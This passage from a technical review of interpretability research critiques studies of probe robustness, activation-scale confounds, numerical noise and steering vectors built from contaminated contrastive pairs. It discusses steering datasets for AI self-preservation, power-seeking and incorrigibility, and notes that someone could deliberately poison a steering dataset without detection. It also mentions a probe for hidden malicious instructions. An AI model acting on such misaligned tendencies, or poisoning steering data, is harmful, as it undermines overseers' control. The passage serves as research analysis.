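| 20,000 | 0.95 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.95 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

From step 4,000 onwards, accuracy stays near 0.95 while mean critical noise falls from 18.3 to 4.7. Late layers also tolerate far more noise than early ones. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the moral distinction becomes more fragile as training continues, especially in the early layers, and that accuracy does not reflect this.

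### The activation-scale confound

A simpler explanation is that critical noise in raw units depends on the *activation scale*, the typical size of the activations at a layer. If every activation at a layer doubles, every distance from the boundary doubles too, and so does the critical noise, but accuracy and the information in the activations stay the same. Reblitz-Richardson measures this scale as the root mean square (RMS) of the activations' entries.

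In OLMo-2 1B, the RMS of the activations grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore about eight times the size of a typical entry in an early layer, but only about the same size as a typical entry in a late layer. Early layers would look more fragile than late layers even if both represented the distinction equally well.

To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson divided the activations at each layer and checkpoint by their RMS, trained new probes and repeated the test. The ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise, which had been 14.7 at step 10,000 and 7.1 at step 36,000, now stayed between 1.8 and 3.1. The mean critical noise over all layers changed little, from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The raw and corrected values imply that the activations shrank to roughly a quarter of their size during this period,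 and that their distances from the probe's boundary shrank roughly in proportion.

A corrected value of 15 means that the noise is 15 times as long as the activation. Under the noise formula, this value corresponds to a mean distance to the boundary of about 15/4 = 3.8 RMS units. An activation with 2,048 entries is about 45 RMS units long, so this distance is roughly 8% of the activation's length.

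Dividing by the RMS doesn't remove every effect of scale, because a few very large entries can dominate the RMS. If one of 2,048 entries grows from 1 to 100 while the others keep a typical size of 1, the RMS rises from 1 to 2.4. For a probe that ignores this entry, the corrected critical noise would fall by a factor of 2.4, although nothing the probe reads has changed. Reblitz-Richardson gives a related reason not to treat the remaining twofold difference between layers as real: the activations also vary by different amounts in different directions, and the shape of this variation differs between layers.

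Activation scale also confounds comparisons between models. In a follow-up, Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-2 1B with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Probes for six areas of morality had a mean critical noise of 5.0 in OLMo-2 and 2.2 in the mixture-of-experts model. Correcting for activation scale raised these values to 10.0 and 8.2, reducing the ratio between them from 2.3 to 1.2.

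Reblitz-Richardson recommends corrected values for comparisons between layers and raw values for comparisons within a layer, including those between checkpoints or architectures. The advice on raw values is too broad, because the decline during training and the gap between architectures both mostly disappeared after correction, even though neither requires comparing different layers. Raw values are safe only when the probes are applied to the same activations, for example when a researcher compares two properties at one layer of one model.

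### Equal accuracy after fine-tuning

The correction removes the main evidence that critical noise reveals a change after accuracy has levelled off. A fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B separately on three texts, each for 1,000 steps with the same settings. The texts were fables and fairy tales, repetitive moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and non-moral prose by Darwin.

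| Training text | Peak accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 0.74 | 7.38 | 6 |
| Moral statements | 0.75 | 5.63 | 10 |
| Darwin | 0.75 | 6.94 | 7 |

The accuracies are nearly identical, but the model trained on moral statements has the lowest critical noise. The size of this difference is hard to judge, because all three averages are exactly what they would be if every fragile layer had a critical noise of 3 and every other layer had 10, the highest level tested. The comparison may therefore depend on three or four layers moving between two neighbouring values on a coarse scale.

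Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the experiment and calculated critical noise directly from the probes' distances to their boundaries. This method requires no random draws or fixed set of noise levels. The raw value was 2.90 for the moral statements and 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two texts. The activations of the first model were also about 10% smaller. After correction for scale, the values were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87, so the order stayed the same.

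The gap between the fairy tales and the moral statements was 1.34 in raw units before the correction and 0.44 in multiples of the RMS after it. Reblitz-Richardson compares these two numbers and concludes that the correction removes about two-thirds of the gap. But the RMS was between 2.2 and 2.5 in these models, and dividing 1.34 by 2.4 would give 0.56 even if all the models had the same activation scale.

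Comparing ratios avoids this problem. Critical noise for the moral statements was 29% and 37% lower than for the other two texts before correction, and 22% and 27% lower after it. Activation scale therefore explains about a quarter of the relative difference, not two-thirds.

The corrected gap of 0.44 is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. Only more fine-tuning runs with different random seeds would show how much it varies between runs. The cause of the gap is also unclear, but Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the sentence templates and came to rely on features with narrow margins. Training on equally repetitive statements without moral content, such as "Copper is a metal", would show whether repetition alone has this effect.

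### Numerical noise in ordinary use

In practice, researchers encounter small numerical differences more often than noise 15 times as long as an activation. These differences arise because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the batch size, the number of texts that a model processes at once. The size of the differences also depends on the number format. Float32 is the most precise of the common formats, followed by float16 and then bfloat16.

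Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in number format and batch size affect 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed in one number format with a batch size of 4, then tested it on activations computed with other formats and batch sizes.

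At the last token of the prompt, changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically moved the activations by 0.5 to 1.3% of their length. In float16, they moved about an eighth as far. Across 1,392 comparisons at this position, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. In a separate check of individual answers, 0.076% changed.

This stability is unsurprising given the noise formula. A disturbance of 1% of an activation's length corresponds to a σ of about 0.01 RMS units, and the moral probes in OLMo-2 1B had a critical noise of about 15. Khatri's models and tasks were different, but their critical noise would have to be about 1,500 times lower for a disturbance this small to reach it.

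Rounding noise isn't equally strong in all directions. Khatri found that it tends to be strongest in the directions where the activations vary most. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that the effect of noise on a linear classifier depends on the noise's variance along the weight vector. If this variance is 25 times the average, the effective σ is five times as large. That would raise 0.01 to 0.05, which is still far too small to affect most answers.

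Rounding noise should matter little for steering vectors as well. Suppose each activation in a pair has an error of 1% of its length, and the difference vector is a tenth as long as the activations. The combined error is then about 14% of the difference vector's length, and the cosine similarity between the noisy and exact difference vectors is 0.99. Averaging over pairs reduces the error further, since Khatri found no systematic drift with batch size.

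When the model generates text, however, a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it outputs, which then changes the rest of the text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of the texts. By the 20th token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of the texts.

Khatri compared how often a probe's answer changed when the generated tokens matched at every recorded position and when they didn't. The figures combine changes of batch size and number format:

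| Probe reads | All texts | Tokens matched | Tokens differed | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

Most of the changed answers at the 20th token come from texts that had diverged. These texts were probably not closer to the probe's boundary from the start, because at the prompt, where both runs still had identical input, they had almost as few changed answers as the texts that did not diverge (first row).

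At the 20th token, 2.76% of answers differed between runs, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average because about as many answers changed in one direction as in the other. The percentage of answers that differed matters more for a monitor that flags individual conversations. Changing the batch size in float32 didn't alter any generated token at the recorded positions or any probe answer in 201,960 comparisons.

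Both tasks were fairly easy, and the batch sizes of 4 to 16 were small compared with those of a busy commercial service. Probes for rare or subtle behaviour may have smaller margins and would then be more sensitive. Khatri had to discard all the float16 results for Gemma because the model's activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent.

### How the model responds to a push

Critical noise measures a probe's tolerance for noise in stored activations. It doesn't measure the model's own tolerance, because the altered activations never pass through the remaining layers, which can weaken or amplify the noise.

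Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers tend to weaken small disturbances. They moved activations along circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured how far the outputs of several later layers moved in response. Activations from real text lie in regions, which they call basins, where a small change has relatively little effect. They also created artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. As these passed through more layers, their growth in length came to resemble that of real activations, which suggests that the model moves unusual activations towards more familiar regions.

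On this account, steering works by pushing an activation from one basin into another. Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, activations from refusals and from helpful answers lay in different basins. Moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

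This is a single example, but they also tested the idea by steering 10,000 tokens of English web text towards Chinese. With the best fixed steering strength, 74.8% of the predicted next tokens were Chinese. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that it landed in the neighbouring basin, raised this to 77.9%. Part of the gain could come from leaving an activation alone when it appears to be in the Chinese basin already, which the method also does. Still, a basin boundary would explain why the effect of steering isn't always proportional to its strength.

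If a model weakens most small disturbances but responds more strongly to a contrastive direction than to a random one, that would be evidence that the direction matters to the model's computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B and five other models. They rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. At every angle in Gemma, rotating towards a wealth or gender direction had a larger effect than rotating towards a random direction for at least 63% of the prompts.

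Completely random directions are a weak comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and so do the differences between them. A contrastive direction could have a larger effect than a random one for that reason alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also averaged the activation differences from 30 random pairs of texts. The resulting directions have the usual statistics of activation differences, but the pairs have no concept in common.

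Their main test compares a push along one direction with a push along a mixture of two. Let x and y be the two parts of the push, each divided by the amount that would produce a fixed response on its own. They fit the combinations that produce this response with

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

At p = 2, an even mixture of the two directions has to be as long as a push along either direction alone to have the same effect, so neither direction is special. At a higher p, the mixture has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which means the model responds more strongly to the separate directions than to mixtures of them.

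| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the model, the layers, the measure of response and other settings. It fell towards 2 as they rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones. The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.42 an even mixture of two contrastive directions has to be only about 6% longer than a push along one of them.

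Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the small effect may result from imperfect directions. In an artificial network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4 for those features, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. This supports their explanation, but the artificial network is much simpler than a language model, so the result doesn't show how accurate the real contrastive directions are.

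A high p doesn't prove that the model uses the direction as a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Also, p is based on how far the later activation moves, regardless of the effect on the output. The prompts were short pieces of web text, most of them presumably unrelated to the concept, so it's unclear from the results whether the model uses the direction when the concept is present.

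The result also doesn't separate the effect of the intended shift c from that of the shared unintended difference b. Contrastive pairs have both in common and randomly paired texts have neither, so either could raise p. If the answer letters are unbalanced, for example, b would include a letter direction, which the model could plausibly treat specially because that direction is needed to answer multiple-choice questions. To measure how much of the response each part can produce, one could compute p for two directions, one from pairs that differ only in the letter and one from pairs with randomised letters.

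## Wrong pairs in the training set

Researchers generate many contrastive pairs automatically and don't always review them, so a training set may contain wrong pairs. The text may be meaningless, the labels may be swapped, or the pair may be about a behaviour other than the intended one.

### Three kinds of error

Let m be the average difference vector of the correct pairs. Suppose that a share ε of the pairs is wrong and that their average difference vector is m′. The difference in means over the whole set is then

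v = (1 − ε)m + εm′

If both halves of the wrong pairs are random text, they have the same average activation, so m′ = 0 and v = (1 − ε)m. If the wrong pairs are correct pairs with swapped labels, m′ = −m and v = (1 − 2ε)m. Both errors shorten the vector without changing its direction, apart from sampling noise, which affects the direction of a shorter vector more. For example, 800 pairs of which 30% have swapped labels give a direction about as noisy as 128 correct pairs would.

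Pairs for another behaviour turn the vector as well. Suppose they make up 30% of the set, and m′ is as long as m and has a cosine similarity of −0.67 with it. If m has length 1, the part of v along m has length

0.7 + 0.3 × (−0.67) = 0.50

and the part at a right angle to m has length 0.3 × √(1 − 0.67²) = 0.22. The vector is half as long along the intended direction, and its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.50/√(0.50² + 0.22²) = 0.91, an angle of about 24 degrees.

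The table gives the length of v along m for different shares of wrong pairs.

| Wrong pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Swapped labels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

For the behaviour with a cosine of −0.67, the vector turns away from m at an increasing rate as the share of wrong pairs rises, because its component along m shrinks while its perpendicular component grows. Its cosine with m is 0.98 at 20% wrong pairs, 0.91 at 30% and 0.75 at 40%.

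Random text is harmless to the direction only if it affects the positive and negative prompts equally. If it replaces a share ε of the positive prompts and none of the negative ones, the vector becomes m + ε(r − μ⁺), where r is the average activation of random text and μ⁺ is the mean of the correct positive activations. The extra term can point in any direction and is large if random text produces unusual activations.

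### How much contamination steering tolerates

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of error on Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They used six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring short-term rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, self-preservation, and incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals). Each behaviour had 800 training pairs and 200 test pairs. They corrupted a share of the training pairs, computed a steering vector, and measured the average logit difference on the test questions.

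Corrupting up to 10 to 20% of the pairs did little harm, whatever the type of corruption. Random strings of characters usually had little effect even when they made up 40% of the pairs. They shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction, as the formula predicts. Swapping the labels of more than 20% of the pairs substantially weakened steering for most behaviours, again mainly by shortening the vector.

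Injecting pairs for another behaviour did the most damage. When the two behaviours had opposing vectors, the contamination weakened steering towards the intended behaviour and raised the score for the injected one. When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller and the intended behaviour sometimes even improved, but the vector still became biased towards the injected behaviour. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone could contaminate a dataset deliberately, and that the change might go unnoticed because the vector still steers towards the intended behaviour.

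However, "injecting" a behaviour may be too strong a description of the opposing case. The cosine of −0.67 in the worked example is between the Llama vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for incorrigibility, so a clean coordination vector already pushes against incorrigibility. Its component along the incorrigibility direction is −0.67, which shrinks to −0.17 with 30% contamination and reaches zero only at about 40%. If the model responds in proportion to these components, the vector with 30% contamination suppresses incorrigibility much less than the clean one but does not promote it.

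The negative cosine is odd, and so is the cosine of −0.57 between incorrigibility and power-seeking, since a model that seeks power might be expected to resist changes to its goals. The vectors may partly encode agreement, because an incorrigible answer usually refuses a proposed change, while a power-seeking answer may accept an offer. If so, adding pairs from one dataset to the other would act partly like swapping the labels on a wording difference they share.

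The main results were similar when a language model rated open-ended answers, though the ratings were noisier. Corruption had little effect on a set of 100 general-knowledge questions. Mixing incorrigibility pairs into the coordination data did not raise the incorrigibility score in Mistral or OLMo, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a rare disagreement between models. With 8,068 training pairs, the harm was about the same and the results varied less between runs. The formula predicts this, since the damage depends on the share of wrong pairs, not their number.

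### Lost length and lost direction

For each model and behaviour, Anderson and colleagues tried steering strengths between −2 and 2 with the clean vector and kept the largest one at which the score was still rising. They then used this strength for every corrupted vector. At that strength, shortening the vector lowers the score even if its direction stays the same.

Part of the measured loss therefore occurs because the vector is shorter, and a researcher can reverse that part by retuning the steering strength. With 20% swapped labels, the vector is 0.6 times its original length, so multiplying the strength by 1/0.6 = 1.67 makes the added vector as long as before. Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering would be almost immune to swapped labels if the strength were tuned to the corrupted vector.

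Retuning should work even if some of the questions used for it have wrong labels. If 20% of their labels are swapped at random, the average logit difference at every strength is 0.6 times its true value, so the strength with the highest average stays the same.

Increasing the steering strength can't repair a rotated vector. In the worked example, doubling the strength restores the component along the intended direction but also doubles the perpendicular component from 0.22 to 0.45.

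### The cone of effective directions

To test how far a steering vector can rotate and still work, Anderson and colleagues corrupted the activations directly instead of the text. They added artificial pairs that made up 30% of the data and clustered in a random direction. Placing the cluster farther out rotated the vector more, so they could choose any angle.

Steering weakened as the angle grew, but results varied widely between the three trials, and in some cases a rotated vector worked better on average than the original. The paper concludes that steering works within a cone of directions around the difference in means. This would explain why moderate contamination does so little harm, since a vector rotated by 24 degrees may still lie inside the cone.

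The experiment doesn't establish that the cone has a sharp edge. It also changes the vector's length as well as its angle, unless the vector is rescaled afterwards. The correct pairs make up 70% of the data, so the part of the vector along m has length 0.7 at every angle. The sideways part has length 0.7 × tan θ, which is 0.33 at 25 degrees, 0.7 at 45 degrees and 1.2 at 60 degrees. The loss at large angles would then come from the growing sideways part, not from a weaker part along m. This would also explain the variation between trials, because some random directions disturb the model more than others.

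*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes a formula in which some rotation is useful. It gives each text its own axis and models the effect of steering as proportional to

(cos θ)ᵖ (sin θ)^q

where θ is the angle between the steering vector and that axis. With p = q, the effect is largest at 45 degrees. The formula could account for the cases in which rotation helped, but it assumes that the two factors multiply, and it implies that a vector pointing exactly along a text's axis would have no effect at all.

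### A robust average

Statisticians have developed averages that wrong data can't easily distort. Anderson and colleagues replaced the mean of each group with one of these, from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. The version below is a simplified one, with the settings that Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, used:

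1. Take half of the group's activations, divide them into ten batches and average each batch. For every entry of the activation, take the median of the ten averages. This gives a provisional centre.
2. Measure how far each activation in the whole group is from this centre, and drop the farthest share τ, where τ is an estimate of the share of wrong activations.
3. Average the remaining activations, leaving out the half used for the provisional centre.

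The researcher does this separately for the positive and negative groups and subtracts one result from the other. Lee and Valiant's original algorithm also drops the farthest activations, but it then combines the rest with the provisional centre instead of averaging them alone.

The method helps when wrong activations tend to lie farther from the centre than correct ones. Suppose a share ε of the positive activations have swapped labels, so that they cluster around the negative mean, a distance D away. The mean of the contaminated group is εD from the centre of the correct activations and (1 − ε)D from the centre of the wrong ones. If both clusters have the same spread, the average squared distance from the contaminated mean is larger for the wrong activations by

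(1 − ε)²D² − ε²D² = (1 − 2ε)D²

This gap is 0.8D² when 10% of the labels are wrong but only 0.2D² when 40% are. Ordinary variation between texts also affects the distances, so the method drops some correct activations and keeps some wrong ones. If the distances were unrelated to which activations were wrong, the method would drop both kinds at the same rate, and the result would be noisier but otherwise the same as the plain average.

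The results fit this account. With random text, the robust vector steered as well as the clean one up to 30% corruption. With swapped labels, it nearly matched the clean vector except at 40%. It recovered much of the lost length, but its angle stayed about the same as the corrupted vector's. It also offset most of the harm from opposing behaviours and made almost no difference on clean data.

Lee and Valiant's theorem doesn't explain this success, because it assumes uncontaminated samples from a single distribution and requires tens of billions of them even with its most permissive settings. In practice, the researcher has to choose τ without knowing how many pairs are wrong, whereas Anderson and Phillips usually set it to the true share of wrong data. They found that on clean data, the simplified method became noticeably less accurate as τ increased, because it discarded more good points.

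### When the robust average discards good pairs

Distance from the mean does not reliably identify wrong activations when they are close together. In one of Anderson and Phillips's synthetic tests, the correct points had 500 dimensions and an average squared distance of 500 from their mean. The wrong points formed a tight cluster at the same distance from that mean, with a tenth of the variance. With 10% contamination, the average squared distance from the mean of all the points is 505 for the correct points and 455 for the wrong ones. A method that starts by removing the points farthest from this mean therefore drops correct points first. The simplified method was much less accurate than the best alternatives in this test, and with heavy contamination it seemed to do worse than the plain mean.

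Similar behaviours can cause the same problem, because the injected activations lie among the correct ones. Suppose a group contains 70 wealth-seeking and 30 power-seeking activations, and the wealth-seeking ones are more spread out. If the 30 farthest activations are all wealth-seeking, dropping them raises the share of power-seeking activations from 30% to 43%. Anderson and colleagues found a case like this in which the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The robust average moved the wealth-seeking vector closer to the power-seeking one than the contamination alone had. In most of the other cases with similar behaviours, the robust average reduced the bias towards the injected behaviour.

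Another possible remedy is to remove a direction from the vector instead of removing pairs. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this for ten concepts with correctly labelled but unbalanced data, in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The imbalance reduced the steering score of one mean-based vector from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583 but needed topic labels. A projection that needed only concept labels raised it to 0.543.

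Removing an unwanted direction works for topics because a topic direction can be nearly perpendicular to the intended one. It would be harmful in the example where the injected behaviour's direction has a cosine of −0.67 with the intended direction. Removing the injected behaviour's direction from that vector would also remove much of the intended direction, lowering the vector's cosine with the intended direction from 0.91 to 0.74.

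### Why other estimators found no outliers

Anderson and colleagues also tested other robust averages, including the median of means without the later steps, trimming each entry separately, and *quantum entropy scoring*. Most gave almost the same steering as the plain difference in means. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers.

This method looks for directions in which the activations vary unusually. It begins to drop points only if the variance along some direction exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in every direction, Anderson and Phillips set the threshold at

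(1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)²

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of activations. With 4,096 dimensions and 800 activations, this is about 13. It has to be high because, with so few activations, chance alone produces a variance of about 11 along some direction. Wrong pairs that add too little variance to cross the threshold go undetected.

Anderson and colleagues suspect that the method failed because there were more dimensions than activations and because the activations weren't Gaussian. Having too few activations can't be the only reason, since robust averages removed only part of the harm even with 8,068 pairs.

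Earlier results on model activations were more encouraging. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that used "field" for a piece of land and 400 that used it for a branch of study. They took the word's activations from four small language models and contaminated the first meaning with up to 45% of the second. Quantum entropy scoring recovered the clean mean almost exactly in all four models, but it needed an extra rule to avoid discarding too many points. A related method without such a rule did much worse than the plain mean. The same Gaussian assumption can therefore make a method drop too few or too many points, depending on the data.

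In Anderson and colleagues' tests, applying the robust average to the difference vectors usually removed less of the harm than applying it to each group. They don't identify the reason. Using the difference vectors seems natural, since subtraction cancels whatever the two halves of a pair share.

Some researchers filter the pairs before averaging. *SafeSteer* (2025) keeps only the half of the pairs with the longest difference vectors, because a short one may mean the model barely distinguishes the two texts. *AutoLexSteer* drops a pair of word lists if a probe on the model's activations separates them with an AUROC below 0.70. Neither filter can catch swapped labels, because reversing a difference vector doesn't change its length, and two lists are equally easy to separate whichever one is called positive. Selecting the longest vectors may even favour noisy pairs, since pair-specific noise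 often accounts for most of a difference vector's length.

A more direct test for swapped labels is to take the dot product of each pair's difference vector with the average of the others. A negative value marks the pair for inspection. The test becomes unreliable as the share of swapped labels approaches half, and it would miss most pairs that show a similar behaviour instead of the intended one.

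### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* represents each activation using only a few features. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original activation.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these features to remove noise. They averaged each feature's strength separately over the positive and negative texts, kept the k features whose averages differed most, and set the others to zero. They then rebuilt the activations and added back the part that the autoencoder had not reproduced. From these activations, they computed either a difference in means or the weights of a linear probe, and used the result to steer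 the model.

They tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features. The success rate is the increase in the share of 50 prompts whose outputs showed the behaviour. The table gives the average over the six behaviours.

| Features kept | Difference in means | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 19.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.0% |
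| 5,000 | 19.0% | 16.3% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Best k for each behaviour | 25.7% | 18.3% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best result for each behaviour, which favours denoising because the best of four denoised results is compared with a single baseline. With any fixed k, denoising made the linear probe worse on average. The difference in means improved by up to 3.7 percentage points in three of the four settings and got slightly worse in the other. For a single behaviour, 4 points is only two of the 50 answers, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

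They also put the discarded features back and amplified them. Steering generally became less successful as the amplification increased, which suggests that these features harm steering when they are strong. The experiment doesn't show how much harm they do at their normal strength.

The training data in these experiments contained no deliberate errors, and denoising isn't well suited to correcting them. Swapped labels reduce every feature's average difference by the same factor, so denoising would keep the same features and not restore the vector's lost length. Pairs for another behaviour create large average differences in that behaviour's features, so denoising is likely to keep those features. Denoising mainly removes the many small differences that remain after averaging, which collecting more pairs also reduces.

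### Wrong labels in probe training

Shortening the difference in means doesn't change a probe's AUROC, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Randomly swapped labels should therefore do little harm to a difference-in-means probe. Anderson and colleagues found that the direction was nearly unchanged, which supports this, although they tested steering and not classification.

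Mishra and colleagues built a difference-in-means probe with its threshold halfway between the two class means. If the classes are the same size, swapping the same share of labels in each moves both means towards each other by the same amount, so the threshold also stays where it was.

When the classes differ in size, wrong labels move the midpoint between their mean scores. Suppose 90 positive texts each score 1, 10 negative texts each score −1, and 20% of the labels in each class are flipped. The group labelled negative now contains 8 negative texts and 18 positive ones, so its mean score is 0.38. The group labelled positive has a mean of 0.95, and the midpoint is 0.67 instead of 0. This shift would not affect the AUROC. It may help explain why *TabPFN* (2025) found that linear discriminant analysis had no robustness to wrong labels in one synthetic test, since with plenty of data, random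 flips don't change that method's direction either.

Logistic regression is more sensitive to wrong labels, because its training weights each activation by the probability the probe gives to the opposite label. If an activation scores 5 on the correct side of the boundary, its weight is 0.007 with the correct label and 0.993 with the wrong one, about 150 times as much. If all the activations have scores of this size and 10% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled activations make up 94% of the total weight. Penalising large values of the probe's weights keeps the scores small, which limits this imbalance and keeps the direction closer to the difference in means.

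*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the extreme case, completely random labels, with a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe read 107,520 numbers per example. When trained on shuffled labels, it had an AUROC of 1.000 on the training data and 0.492 on test data with the real labels. Shuffling the labels is also a useful check on the test procedure, because a test AUROC well above 0.5 would mean something was wrong with the test.

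In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on label noise. They randomly flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels in 113 datasets, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on correct labels. They expected noise to harm probes on sparse autoencoder features less, since a small set of meaningful features should leave less room to fit wrong labels. But on average these probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression at any noise level.

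Real labelling errors may not be random. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The models' majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. In an earlier check by the dataset's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13%. The models may have made mistakes, but many of the disputed sentences labelled as grammatical looked ungrammatical.

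They then trained probes on the original labels and tested them on new sentences, using the models' majority judgement as the correct answer. Logistic regression and a classifier that used a single autoencoder feature were about equally accurate overall, but the single feature did considerably better on sentences where the majority judgement differed from the original label. Logistic regression may have learned a pattern in the annotators' mistakes, which it couldn't have done if the mistakes were random. If it did learn such a pattern, the wrong labels acted like pairs for another behaviour and turned the probe towards whatever misled the annotators. A test set labelled by the same people would count the resulting errors as correct answers.
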